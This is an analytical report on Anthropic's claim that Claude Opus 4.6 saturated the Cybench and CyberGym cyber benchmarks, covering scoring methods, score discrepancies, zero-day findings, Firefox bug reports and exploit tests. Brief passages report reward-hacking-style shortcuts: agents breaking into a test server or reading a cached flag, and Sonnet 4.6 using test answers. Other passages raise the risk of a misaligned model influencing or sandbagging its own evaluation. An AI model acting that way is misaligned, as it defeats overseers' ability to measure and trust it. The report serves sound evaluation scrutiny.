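# Claude Opus 4.6 and the saturation of the cyber benchmarks Cybench and CyberGym

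## What Anthropic claimed and what the two benchmarks measure

The AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a large language model, in February 2026. Alongside it, Anthropic published a system card, a roughly 200-page document on what the model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. Part of the card covers cybersecurity, where the same skills help defenders repair software and attackers break into it. Anthropic measured these skills largely with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a program can score. The headline figures come from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and CyberGym, a set of 1,507 real bugs from open-source software.

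Anthropic wrote in section 1.2.4.3 of its *System Card* (2026) that Opus 4.6 "has saturated all of our current cyber evaluations", with about 100% on Cybench (pass@30) and 66% on CyberGym (pass@1). Pass@1 is the share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt, and pass@30 is the share that it solves at least once in 30 attempts. Anthropic concluded that it could "no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression" or draw meaningful signals from them about future models. It added that its testers had seen abilities that the benchmarks do not capture, including some it had not expected until later.

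Saturation is the state of a benchmark on which scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones. A full score still carries information, since it shows that the model is at least good enough for the hardest task in the set. What disappears is the upper bound. Anthropic treats several of its tests as "rule-out" evaluations: as long as a model fails them, the company can argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability for which the test stands in. Once a model passes, that argument is gone, and the score gives no hint of how far past the mark the model's ability reaches. (A score of 66% is an awkward fit for this definition, since it leaves roughly 500 of CyberGym's tasks unsolved.)

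The scores had no formal consequence under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the version in force when the card appeared, describes the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. It groups safeguards into graded AI Safety Levels, and a model that crosses a capability threshold needs stronger safeguards. The policy had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for the automation of AI research, and Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the next one in either field. It had no threshold for cyber risk at any level, as Anthropic noted in the sentence just before the scores, so a model could solve every challenge in the suite without triggering any rule. Anthropic voluntarily promised harder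 evaluations and closer monitoring for misuse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect later that month, on 24 February.

Anthropic runs cyber tests with two kinds of attacker in mind. One is an unskilled criminal who could use a model to attack poorly defended targets or many targets at once. The other is a state with few resources that could use a highly autonomous model to operate like the most sophisticated hacking groups. To test for these threats, Anthropic uses Cybench for general coverage, along with custom challenges developed with outside partners and designed to be harder and closer to real attacks. Anthropic reports CyberGym elsewhere in the system card, among the general capability results.

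### Cybench

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) contains 40 capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), security exercises in which the solver exploits a planted weakness to retrieve a secret string, the flag. A correct flag scores 1 and anything else scores 0. The tasks come from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024: 17 from HackTheBox, 12 from SekaiCTF, 9 from Glacier and 2 from HKCert.

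The tasks fall into six categories. Sixteen are on cryptography, eight on web security, six on reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does without its source code), four on forensics and four are miscellaneous. Only two are on "pwn", the competitors' word for taking control of software or the machine that runs it, which is perhaps the closest category to what people usually mean by hacking. A CTF also tends to test one skill at a time, as Zhang and colleagues concede, whereas a real intrusion may chain several weaknesses together.

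Zhang and colleagues had the language model attempt each task in a loop. The model reads the task description and writes a command. A container (a sealed-off software environment) executes the command under Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security tools. The output goes back to the model, which writes its next command, and so on until it submits an answer or runs out of steps. If the task involves a server to attack, that server runs in its own container, which the model can reach only over the network. Zhang and colleagues separated the two because, in an early set-up, one agent got into the server through the test environment without solving the puzzle, and another recovered a flag that the set-up process had left in a cache.

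A harness is the set of tools, prompts, limits and control loop through which a model attempts a task, and the same model can score quite differently in different harnesses. With three attempts per task, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 17.5% of Cybench in the standard harness and 10% in one with a more flexible terminal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 17.5% to 20%. A Cybench score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 in a different harness from the one used in 2024.

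Zhang and colleagues measured each task's difficulty by its first solve time, which is how long the first human team took to solve it during the competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes and are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. First solve time is a better measure of difficulty than points that organisers assign in advance, but still only a rough one. HackTheBox published no first solve times, so the researchers used the fastest time among the eight teams that had solved every challenge, and some other team may have been quicker. For the two HKCert tasks, they inferred the times from announcements in a chat channel. A typical professional would presumably take longer than the fastest of hundreds or thousands of teams.

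Cybench left models a lot of room to improve when it appeared. In the original experiments, eight models got one attempt at each of the 40 tasks, with at most 15 steps and a memory of only the last three exchanges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving 7 tasks. GPT-4o solved 5, and Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1-preview solved 4 each. No unaided model solved a task that took the first successful human team more than 11 minutes. When given subtasks, a series of intermediate questions that lead the model towards the flag, GPT-4o solved one task that took the first successful team 52 minutes.

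Zhang and colleagues chose recent competitions so that models would be unlikely to have seen the solutions in training. This protection weakens as models are trained on newer data. Opus 4.6's training data include public web pages up to May 2025, more than a year after the last of the four competitions put its challenges online. This does not show that the model memorised any answers. Anthropic says it takes steps to decontaminate its evaluations, though it also calls decontamination "not an exact science".

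### CyberGym

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses real software instead of puzzles. It contains 1,507 vulnerabilities that the developers of 188 open-source projects have already fixed. The projects include the encryption library OpenSSL and the video tool FFmpeg, and the median codebase has 1,117 files and about 387,000 lines. All the vulnerabilities come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs programs on random inputs and records which inputs make them fail.

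CyberGym covers only memory-safety bugs, mainly in C and C++ programs. These bugs cause a program to read or write memory it shouldn't. They are common and serious, accounting for more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities according to industry reports that Wang and colleagues cite. They are also easy to test for, because a developer can compile a program with a sanitizer, a set of built-in checks that crash the program when it makes a bad memory access. Scoring therefore needs no human judge. This focus excludes logic errors, cryptographic weaknesses and flaws in web or mobile applications.

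In the main task, Level 1, the agent receives the source code from before the fix, a working copy of the program, and a description of the bug. The descriptions have a median length of 24 words and usually give the bug's type, cause and approximate location. The agent must produce a proof of concept (PoC), an input that triggers the vulnerability. It can submit a candidate, see how the program reacts and try again.

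In one example run, the description given to GPT-4.1 named a function that reads a certain image format and the condition under which it fails, a data block shorter than the code expects. The agent searched the source for the function, worked out how the format lays out such blocks and found a sample image among the project's files. It then built a malformed image, which had no effect until the agent added a single byte and the program crashed.

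CyberGym counts a PoC as successful only if it crashes the version before the fix and does not crash the version after it, a rule called the differential pass. The second condition shows that the agent hit the bug in the description and not some other flaw. Wang and colleagues found 759 PoCs that failed the benchmark because they crashed the repaired versions. When they traced the causes, they identified 18 incomplete fixes and 9 zero-days, which are vulnerabilities the software's maintainers did not yet know about.

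Three further levels change how much the agent knows at the start.

| Level | What the agent receives | Situation it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Source code before the fix, no description | An open search for bugs |
| 1 (main task) | Source code and a short description | A public report without a working PoC |
| 2 | The same, plus the trace of the crash, with function names and line numbers | A report that gives the exact location |
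| 3 | The same, plus the fix and the repaired source code | A patch that many users have not yet installed |

Anthropic's 66% is a Level 1 score, and Level 1 requires less than either of two tasks that people easily confuse with it. The first is finding a bug that nobody has described, when the agent does not know where to look or whether there is anything to find. GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the vulnerabilities without a description (Level 0) and about 9% with one (Level 1). The second task is building a working attack. A PoC that crashes a program proves that the flaw exists, but an attacker normally wants to control the program, which takes further and often harder work. Wang and colleagues leave exploitation to future versions of the benchmark, since scoring it would need a finer test of success than a crash.

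Even so, the main task is difficult. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which human experts needed around five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report. In a revised version of their paper that includes OpenAI's GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 without extended reasoning had the best score on the full benchmark, 17.9%. On a random subset of 300 tasks, GPT-5 scored 7.7% with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning. Models did worst on tasks with long reference PoCs. When the reference PoC was longer than 100 bytes, as it is in about two thirds of the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 succeeded only around 10% of the time.

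Wang and colleagues also checked for memorisation by comparing four models' success on bugs from before and after each model's training cutoff. They found no significant difference. Nobody can repeat that comparison for Opus 4.6 with these tasks, because the newest vulnerability in the set became public in April 2025 and the model's training data run to May 2025.

Wang and colleagues think that skill at reproducing bugs predicts skill at finding them. They ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the latest versions of 431 projects without bug descriptions, and confirmed 7 zero-days from GPT-4.1 and 22 from GPT-5. GPT-5 also did better on the reproduction task. This is encouraging for the benchmark, but the comparison covers only two models.

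### One attempt or thirty

The two headline scores use different measures, and the gap between the measures can be enormous. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave what is now the usual way to compute them. Let a model attempt a task n times and succeed c times. The estimate for k attempts is then

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over all tasks, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, are all failures. Subtracting it from 1 leaves the chance that at least one succeeds.

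Suppose a model solves a task in 3 of 30 attempts. For k = 1 the formula gives 1 − 27/30, so the task counts 0.10 towards pass@1. For k = 10 it gives about 0.72. For k = 30 it gives 1, because only 27 attempts failed and so no set of 30 can be all failures. A single success in 30 would also give 1. A model that solved every task in a benchmark in 3 of 30 attempts would score 10% on pass@1 and 100% on pass@30.

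*Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on code-writing agents, points out that the formula assumes the attempts are independent and n is reasonably large compared with k. With 30 attempts and k = 30, the second assumption fails, and the estimate for each task is either 0 or 1, depending on whether any attempt succeeded. On a task with a true success rate of 10%, about 1 in 24 batches of 30 attempts would contain no success.

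Neither measure suits every purpose. Chen and colleagues note that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle, which already knows the tests, pick the best of k answers. That is unrealistic for a programmer who wants one correct suggestion. It is less so for someone hunting a flag, who can tell when they have found it and can try thirty times if failure has no consequences. An intruder on a live network may get only one try. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in the card, saying that web attacks leave room for failed attempts because the attacker can test locally, while success over many attempts may be of little direct use to a novice who needs the model to work alone.

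Anthropic ran each CyberGym task once. On Cybench, it ran 37 of the 40 tasks 30 times each and left out the other three because of infrastructure and time constraints. The scores of about 100% on Cybench and 66% on CyberGym are therefore not comparable, and the CyberGym score would almost certainly have been higher with 30 attempts per task. To explain why it considered Cybench saturated, Anthropic cited the success rate on single attempts, which it described as nearly 100%, rather than pass@30.

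## The scores and the trend across Claude models

Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 93% of single attempts at Cybench, averaged over the 37 tasks it ran, and described this rate as nearly 100%. It reported 79% for Claude Opus 4.5, the previous Opus model, and 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model from a different line. The failure rate therefore fell from 40% for Sonnet 4.5 to 21% for Opus 4.5 and 7% for Opus 4.6. At 30 attempts per task, 7% is about 78 failures in 1,110 attempts.

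### Reading 93% and 100% together

An invented example shows how a pass@30 score of 100% fits with an average of 0.93. Suppose the model solves 34 tasks every time and the other 3 in only 4 of 30 attempts each, or about 13% of the time. The average is then

(34 × 1 + 3 × 0.13) / 37 ≈ 0.93

and pass@30 is still 100%.

The same two figures would also result if the model failed twice in 30 attempts on every one of the 37 tasks, because the average would again be 0.93. A task that the model solved at least once can account for at most 29 failures, so 78 failures must come from at least 3 tasks. The figures don't show whether the failures cluster in 3 tasks or spread over all 37. If they cluster, Cybench still contains a few tasks on which an attacker with one try would usually fail, and on which a better model could show progress. If they spread evenly, the model fails occasionally on every task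 and is not especially weak on any of them.

In Anthropic's harness, the model had a code editor and a tool for running several terminal sessions at once, inside Kali Linux. Anthropic also watched for refusals, which can make a model look weaker than it is, and did not see them lower its performance. The original experiments in 2024 used a different harness, so the rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 17.5% to 93% reflects both better models and changed test conditions. The published figures are not enough to separate the two effects, so a fair comparison has to start with Sonnet 4.5.

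### CyberGym

Opus 4.6 reproduced 66.6% of the 1,507 vulnerabilities in CyberGym with one attempt at each, compared with 51.0% for Opus 4.5 and 29.8% for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic left the effort setting at its default and turned off extended thinking, in which Claude reasons at length before it answers. It instead gave the model a "think" tool to write out its reasoning between actions.

These settings are modest compared with those for most of the general capability tests in the card, where Anthropic used maximum effort and let the model decide how long to think. More reasoning might have raised the CyberGym score, as it did for GPT-5, but Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 did better with thinking disabled on BrowseComp, a web-search test.

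### The wider suite of hacking challenges

Anthropic also has a wider suite of CTFs that combines Cybench tasks with its own challenges, and it scores the suite by pass@30. In every category, the task count in the card's written description differs from the total given with the result.

| Category | Tasks in the description | Tasks in the result | Solved by Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 15 | 13 | 13 |
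| Cryptography | 22 | 18 | 16 |
| Pwn | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Reverse engineering | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Network | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| All five | 58 | 49 | 45 |

The system card for Opus 4.5, published in November 2025, has the same descriptions and totals, except that its network total is 6. Perhaps the descriptions are left over from an older version of the suite, but Anthropic gives no explanation alongside the results in either card. The mismatch matters little for the headline claims, but it makes it hard to know how difficult the 49 tasks are, because the difficulty grades appear only in the descriptions. Of the 58 tasks described there, 29 are "easy", meaning one person would need less than an hour and a half, and 14 are "hard", meaning more than four hours. (Anthropic calls these times very rough.) None is in the top grade, "expert".

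Opus 4.6 failed to solve four tasks, two in cryptography and two in pwn, although Anthropic wrote that the model had saturated all of the company's cyber evaluations. None of the four can be from Cybench, because the model solved every Cybench task that Anthropic ran.

Opus 4.6 failed four of the 49 tasks, but its failure rate was probably higher on Anthropic's own challenges, since most of the 49 come from Cybench. Cybench has 32 tasks in web security, cryptography, pwn and reverse engineering, and Anthropic left out at most 3 of them. If Anthropic sorts the tasks as Cybench's creators do, between 17 and 20 of the 49 are its own. Opus 4.6 then solved between 13 and 16 of those, or 76% to 80%. It may have failed every cryptography challenge that Anthropic added, because it solved 16 of the 18 cryptography tasks and up to 16 of the 18 come from Cybench. Anthropic designed its own challenges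 to be harder than public ones, and Opus 4.6 apparently had not saturated them.

Later in February, Anthropic reported the same five results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which it rated generally below Opus 4.6. It described Sonnet 4.6 as "close to saturating" the evaluations, which is inconsistent with its statement that Opus 4.6 had already saturated them. The tie suggests that the suite had stopped being useful, because two models that Anthropic considered different in ability scored the same.

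Scores rose most steeply on the network challenges, where a model has to explore several connected machines and break into them. Anthropic considers these challenges the closest to real operations and particularly informative about risk. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic reported the first network challenge that any Claude model had solved without assistance. Three months later, Opus 4.6 solved all 5. But 5 tasks are very few, and the earlier list had 6, so Opus 4.6 might have scored 5 out of 6 on that list.

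### From Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.8

The series also includes Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In an April 2026 system card, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its "most capable frontier model to date", but it did not release the model to the general public. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are general-release models. The CyberGym scores for all three come from the Opus 4.8 system card, which Anthropic published in May 2026.

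Cybench has three columns because Anthropic changed the subset of tasks twice. The 39-task and 37-task scores come from Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The 35-task scores come from *Section 3*, an unofficial web summary of the cyber chapter in the Mythos Preview system card.

| Model | Cybench, 39 tasks | Cybench, 37 tasks | Cybench, 35 tasks | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
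| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | – | 29.8% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 51.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | – | 0.93 | 1.00 | 66.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | – | 0.90 | 0.96 | 65.2% |
| Mythos Preview | – | – | 1.00 | 83.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | – | – | – | 73.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | – | – | – | 78.8% |

All the scores are pass@1. According to a companion page of the same summary, Mythos Preview had 10 attempts per task on the 35-task subset, and the other models had 30. Opus 4.5's CyberGym score is 50.63% in its own card, averaged across five runs over 1,505 tasks, and 51.0% in the Opus 4.6 card. The last three CyberGym scores are for models without the safeguards that normally block this kind of work.

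Opus 4.5 thus has three different Cybench scores, which differ by up to 10 points. Anthropic's removal of some tasks can explain at most part of the difference. Opus 4.6's 7% failure rate on 37 tasks is equivalent to failing 2.6 tasks every time (0.07 × 37). Removing its two worst tasks would eliminate less than 2 of that 2.6, since the model solved each of them at least once. The remaining 0.6 or more, spread over 35 tasks, would give a score of at most about 0.98, or 0.99 with generous rounding. Removing two tasks could raise Opus 4.5's score to at most 0.84, well short of 0.89.

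The same reasoning applies to the earlier change from 39 tasks to 37. Even removing two tasks that Opus 4.5 always solved would have lowered its score only from 0.82 to about 0.81, but Anthropic reported 0.79. These calculations assume that each smaller subset is part of the larger one. If it is, Anthropic must have changed something else between the cards, for example by rerunning the attempts, repairing faulty tasks or adjusting the harness.

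The models rank in the same order despite these changes. Opus 4.6 leads Opus 4.5 by 14 points on 37 tasks and by 11 on 35, and it leads Sonnet 4.6 by 3 or 4 points on both. The absolute scores are much less reliable, because the same model's score can differ between two cards by almost as much as scores rise from one generation to the next. Scores are therefore comparable only within a column. If the 35-task figures are right, they also strengthen the case that Cybench is saturated, since Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both have a perfect average there, though they are 16.5 points apart on CyberGym. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic no longer lists Cybench among its cyber evaluations.

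CyberGym scores still differed between models after February. The share of unsolved tasks fell from 49% with Opus 4.5 to 33% with Opus 4.6, 27% with Opus 4.7 and 21% with Opus 4.8. With Mythos Preview it was 17%, or about 255 tasks. This ranking matches Anthropic's overall judgement that Opus 4.8 is stronger than Opus 4.7 and weaker than Mythos Preview. The improvement also bears out Anthropic's expectation in the Opus 4.6 card that scores on other cyber benchmarks would rise quickly, as they had on Cybench.

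The score from a single run over 1,507 tasks can vary by about a point through luck, so the 1.4-point gap between Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 may be chance. The gains of 21 points from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 and 16 points from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 are far too large to be luck.

The step from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 is harder to judge because the harness may have changed. Opus 4.6's older score of 66.6% was still current in April, when *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news article about the launch, compared it with Mythos Preview's 83.1%. In its May card, Anthropic compared Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview and Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 had the same 65.2% as in February, so Anthropic probably carried the old result over. For a different test in that card, Anthropic used newer runs of Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview and noted that their figures had shifted slightly. Anthropic also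 didn't give the thinking and effort settings for CyberGym in May, as it had in February.

A better harness would raise the later scores even if the models themselves had not improved. Suppose Opus 4.6 would score 5 points higher under the settings used for Opus 4.7. The gap between the two would then shrink from 6.5 points to 1.5, which is within the range of luck, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 would fall from 16.5 points to 11.5. Most of the rise since Sonnet 4.5 would remain. Both Opus models would have to be tested under the same settings to determine how much of the 6.5-point gap is due to the model.

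With safeguards switched on, Opus 4.8 reproduced 1.0% of the CyberGym vulnerabilities and Opus 4.7 reproduced 7.1%. The more capable model scored lower because Anthropic's safeguards affect it more. Opus 4.8's 78.8% score without safeguards therefore measures its capability, while 1.0% is closer to what an ordinary user could get from it on these tasks.

### Who ran the tests

Anthropic ran all the Cybench and CyberGym tests behind these scores itself, on its own models. Comparisons with other companies' models are even less rigorous. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026), a trade-press comparison of Mythos Preview with its rivals, notes that Anthropic used its own harness, while the rivals' figures come from their makers' published materials and were not independently verified.

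The version of the model tested can also vary. During training, Anthropic saves snapshots of a model, including some without safety training, and tests several of them. For many of its dangerous-capability evaluations, it reports the highest score from any snapshot, which is sensible when the aim is to avoid underestimating a risk. Cybench is one of these evaluations, so the 0.93 may come from a snapshot other than the released model. It may also be slightly inflated, as the best of several results tends to be.

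A more unusual limit is that Opus 4.6 helped with its own evaluation. Anthropic disclosed in section 1.2.4.4 of the card that its staff used the model extensively, through the coding tool Claude Code, to debug the evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. It acknowledged that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could use such access to influence how its own abilities are measured. It also warned that hurried teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

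Anthropic did not consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6. It argued that its training methods are unlikely to produce a model with coherent, dangerous goals, and that it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second argument is somewhat circular, because it also relies partly on evaluations. Opus 4.6's score on Cybench is reassuring because it was near the maximum, and a model that wanted to hide its abilities would have aimed for a low score. The same reasoning doesn't apply to CyberGym, where a third of the tasks remained unsolved.

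Ordinary mistakes seem a more likely problem than sabotage. In its tests of autonomous research, Anthropic found grading and validation failures that could have affected scores, though it did not think they changed the overall picture. On a forecasting task, a transcript review showed that Sonnet 4.6's two best results were invalid because the model had used the test answers. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered Opus 4.6's published BrowseComp scores after a better detection method flagged more unintended solutions. Anthropic does not mention a comparable review in its accounts of the Cybench and CyberGym results. Automatic scoring protects against a lenient judge, but agents can still take shortcuts, as one did in the early Cybench trials when it found a cached flag.

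## Evidence from red teaming, vulnerability discovery and government tests

Besides automatically scored results, the system card contains two claims based on what Anthropic's testers saw when they worked with Opus 4.6. In section 1.2.4.3, Anthropic wrote that internal testing had revealed "signs of capabilities we expected to appear further in the future", which earlier models could not demonstrate. In section 8.4, it described its own red teaming, in which testers probe what an attacker could do with the model. Opus 4.6 was noticeably more capable than Opus 4.5 on a variety of tasks in these tests, but it "failed at many of the hardest and most advanced tasks".

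The first claim sounds more alarming than the second, though both can be true. Anthropic doesn't name the early capabilities, describe the tasks that revealed them or say how often the model succeeded, so nobody outside the company can check the claim. Anthropic doesn't explain why it left these details out, but it may have done so because a list of the model's new offensive skills could help attackers. The second claim has no numbers either, but it implies that Anthropic already had tasks Opus 4.6 could not do when it reported that the model had saturated all of its cyber evaluations.

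Unlike a fixed test, red teaming lets testers follow up when a model does something unexpected and set tasks that no program could score. But the result is a judgement by employees of the company that sells the model, and nobody can repeat the exercise on the next model without a published list of tasks.

### More than 500 zero-days

On 5 February 2026, the day Opus 4.6 was released, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues reported on Anthropic's red-team site that they had used the model to find more than 500 high-severity zero-days in open-source software. Some had gone unnoticed for decades, in projects that others had been testing automatically for years.

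The researchers put the model in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with the latest versions of the projects. The model could use ordinary utilities, debuggers and fuzzers (programs that feed software many random inputs). The researchers gave it no instructions on how to use these tools and no custom harness with specialist knowledge about finding bugs.

The search was mainly for memory corruption bugs, which are easy to confirm and which CyberGym also covers. Claude then criticised its own findings, removed duplicates and ranked the rest. For the first round, Anthropic's security researchers validated every vulnerability and wrote the patches by hand. As the number of findings grew, the company brought in outside researchers to help. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) also describes each of the 500 or so findings as validated.

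This open search is closer to real security research than CyberGym's main task, in which the model starts with a description of the bug. The model also could not have memorised the answers, because nobody had published them.

Carlini and colleagues describe three of the bugs. In GhostScript, which processes PostScript and PDF files, Claude tried fuzzing and reading the code directly, without success. It then read the project's change history, found an earlier security fix and identified another place that needed the same fix. In OpenSC, a smart-card tool, Claude found a flaw in code that fuzzers rarely reach. The third bug, in the GIF library CGIF, depended on a false assumption that compressed data is always smaller than the original. A fuzzer could have run every line of that library and still missed the bug. Carlini and colleagues chose these three bugs to illustrate the advantages of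 language models over other tools, so the bugs are probably not typical of the 500.

The main gap in the report is that Carlini and colleagues don't say how many projects they scanned, what the scanning cost or how many of the model's candidates turned out to be wrong. People had to check the candidates, so 500 confirmed bugs would be a much weaker result if Claude had proposed 50,000 than if it had proposed 600. Carlini and colleagues also don't compare Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 on the same code or estimate what human researchers would have found in the same time.

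The number is large by earlier standards. According to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, an AI model first found an unknown vulnerability in 2024, and reported counts were in single or double digits for most of 2025. But a count depends on how much code somebody scans as well as on how good the model is, so the jump to 500 does not measure how much the model improved.

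Outsiders could check only the three bugs Anthropic described. Two weeks after the announcement, Malcolm (2026), in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, told a security mailing list that none of the three seemed to have a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. He found fixes for all three in the projects' source code, but only CGIF had released its fix. He wondered whether the maintainers considered the bugs less significant than Anthropic did, and whether the other findings lacked CVEs too. A missing CVE doesn't show that a bug is trivial, and the fixes suggest that all three were real. But without CVEs, the "high-severity" label was, as far as the public could tell, Anthropic's own.

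Some specialists found the claim believable anyway. Willison (2026) quoted a former vulnerability researcher who said that the researchers he talks to "do not think this is a joke". He argued that vulnerability research suits language models because it relies on known patterns and gives quick feedback. Outside Anthropic, the AI security firm Aisle reported finding all 12 of the zero-days disclosed in the January 2026 patch for OpenSSL, according to the security company Intel 471. This makes it more plausible that AI systems can find bugs in heavily checked code, though it is weak evidence about Opus 4.6 in particular.

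Anthropic later published some of the missing figures for a different model. It scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview and flagged 6,202 issues as high or critical severity, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws*. Anthropic and six outside firms assessed 1,752 of these and confirmed more than 90% as real. That rate can't be applied to Opus 4.6, because it is a weaker model and its findings went through a different process.

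### Firefox

The work on Mozilla's Firefox browser is a better test, because the software's own developers judged the results. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that they wanted something harder than CyberGym after noticing in late 2025 that Opus 4.5 was "close to solving all tasks" in it. This is hard to reconcile with the 51.0% Anthropic reported for Opus 4.5. Perhaps they were counting tasks solved at least once in many attempts, but they don't say so.

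Anthropic first tested Opus 4.6 on old Firefox vulnerabilities and reported that it reproduced a high percentage of them. Since some of these might have been in the training data, the researchers then had it look for unknown bugs in the current version. After twenty minutes, the model reported its first one, in the part of the browser that runs JavaScript, and three Anthropic researchers confirmed it. By the time they had validated and filed that bug, the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed Firefox. Mozilla then asked Anthropic to submit everything in bulk without checking each item first.

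In two weeks Opus 4.6 discovered 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Over the whole project Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and sent 112 reports. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* confirms the 22 CVEs and the 14 high-severity bugs, and adds that Anthropic found 90 other bugs. Some of the less serious ones overlapped with what fuzzers normally find, but the model also found kinds of logic error that fuzzers had missed. Mozilla's engineers said AI-assisted bug reports have a mixed record but that these were different, largely because each came with a small test case that let them reproduce the problem quickly.

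This gives the denominator that the February post lacked, at least for the reports. Of the 112 reports, 22 (about one in five) described a security vulnerability, and 14 (one in eight) described a serious one. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) describes the rest as non-security issues such as crashes and logic errors, so they were not necessarily false alarms. But they show that a crash is not always a vulnerability, which is why it matters who assigns the severity.

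Ben Asher and colleagues also offer a rough comparison with human output. The 14 serious bugs equal almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in 2025, which implies a little over 70 for the year. That is impressive for two weeks. Mozilla compares the work to the early days of fuzzing and expects a substantial backlog of newly discoverable bugs. The first user of a new method gets the easy ones, so the pace may not last. Ben Asher and colleagues nonetheless call frontier models "world-class vulnerability researchers". Supporting that claim would require a trial in which people and models search the same code for the same time.

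#### From a bug to an exploit

CyberGym only tests whether a model can make a program crash, so Ben Asher and colleagues built their own evaluation of exploits, which are working attacks that make a program do what the attacker wants. They gave Opus 4.6 the vulnerabilities it had found and asked it to write exploits for them. They counted an exploit as a success only if it could read and write a file on the target machine.

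The researchers ran the test several hundred times, for about $4,000, and Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit in two cases. Both exploits worked only because the researchers had switched off some of Firefox's usual protections, most importantly the sandbox, which limits the damage from such bugs.

The result qualifies the February findings by showing that a model can be very good at finding bugs and still rarely be able to exploit them. In early 2026 that favoured defenders, who need to find bugs but not exploit them. But the cost works out at around $2,000 per exploit, which is not much for a serious attacker, though a real attack would also have to get past the sandbox. Ben Asher and colleagues say that finding a bug costs about a tenth as much as exploiting one, but they do not give the cost of the search.

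They expected the gap between finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them to close soon, and it narrowed within weeks. Intel 471 says, second-hand, that Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times under similar conditions. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, calls the model's ability a "step-change" over earlier models and says it could combine separate pieces into complete attacks. The change is much less visible on CyberGym, where Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are 16.5 points apart.

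### The American assessment

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, had one week with Opus 4.6 before its release. According to Anthropic's card, CAISI and other government partners tested whether the model could solve hundreds of cyber challenges by itself and whether it could help human specialists with real tasks. The evaluation uncovered new vulnerabilities in open-source and closed-source software, which CAISI planned to report to the maintainers. It used tens of millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and some sessions lasted several days.

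This test goes beyond Cybench and CyberGym by including closed-source software and help to specialists. Closed-source software is harder to study because the tester usually can't read its source code. Helping specialists is arguably the more realistic case, since a capable attacker would work with the model instead of leaving it to work alone. CAISI also had no commercial interest in the result.

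Anthropic published no scores from the assessment. Its account doesn't give the share of challenges solved, the number or severity of the vulnerabilities, or how the specialists did without the model. It also doesn't make clear whether Opus 4.6 found the vulnerabilities alone or the specialists found them with the model's help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model's cyber abilities before release, but the card has no cyber scores from that test.

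CAISI did publish a score for Opus 4.6 in May 2026, in its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. It reported that Opus 4.6 solved 46% of a set of CTFs called CTF-Archive-Diamond, compared with 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 32% for DeepSeek's model. Opus 4.6 therefore still had plenty of room to improve on some CTFs, though this result doesn't show what CAISI found in its week with Opus 4.6.

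### A simulated attack on a company

The most informative government results come from AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model must complete a 32-step attack, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Unlike in a typical CTF, the model has to use what it learns at one step in later ones.

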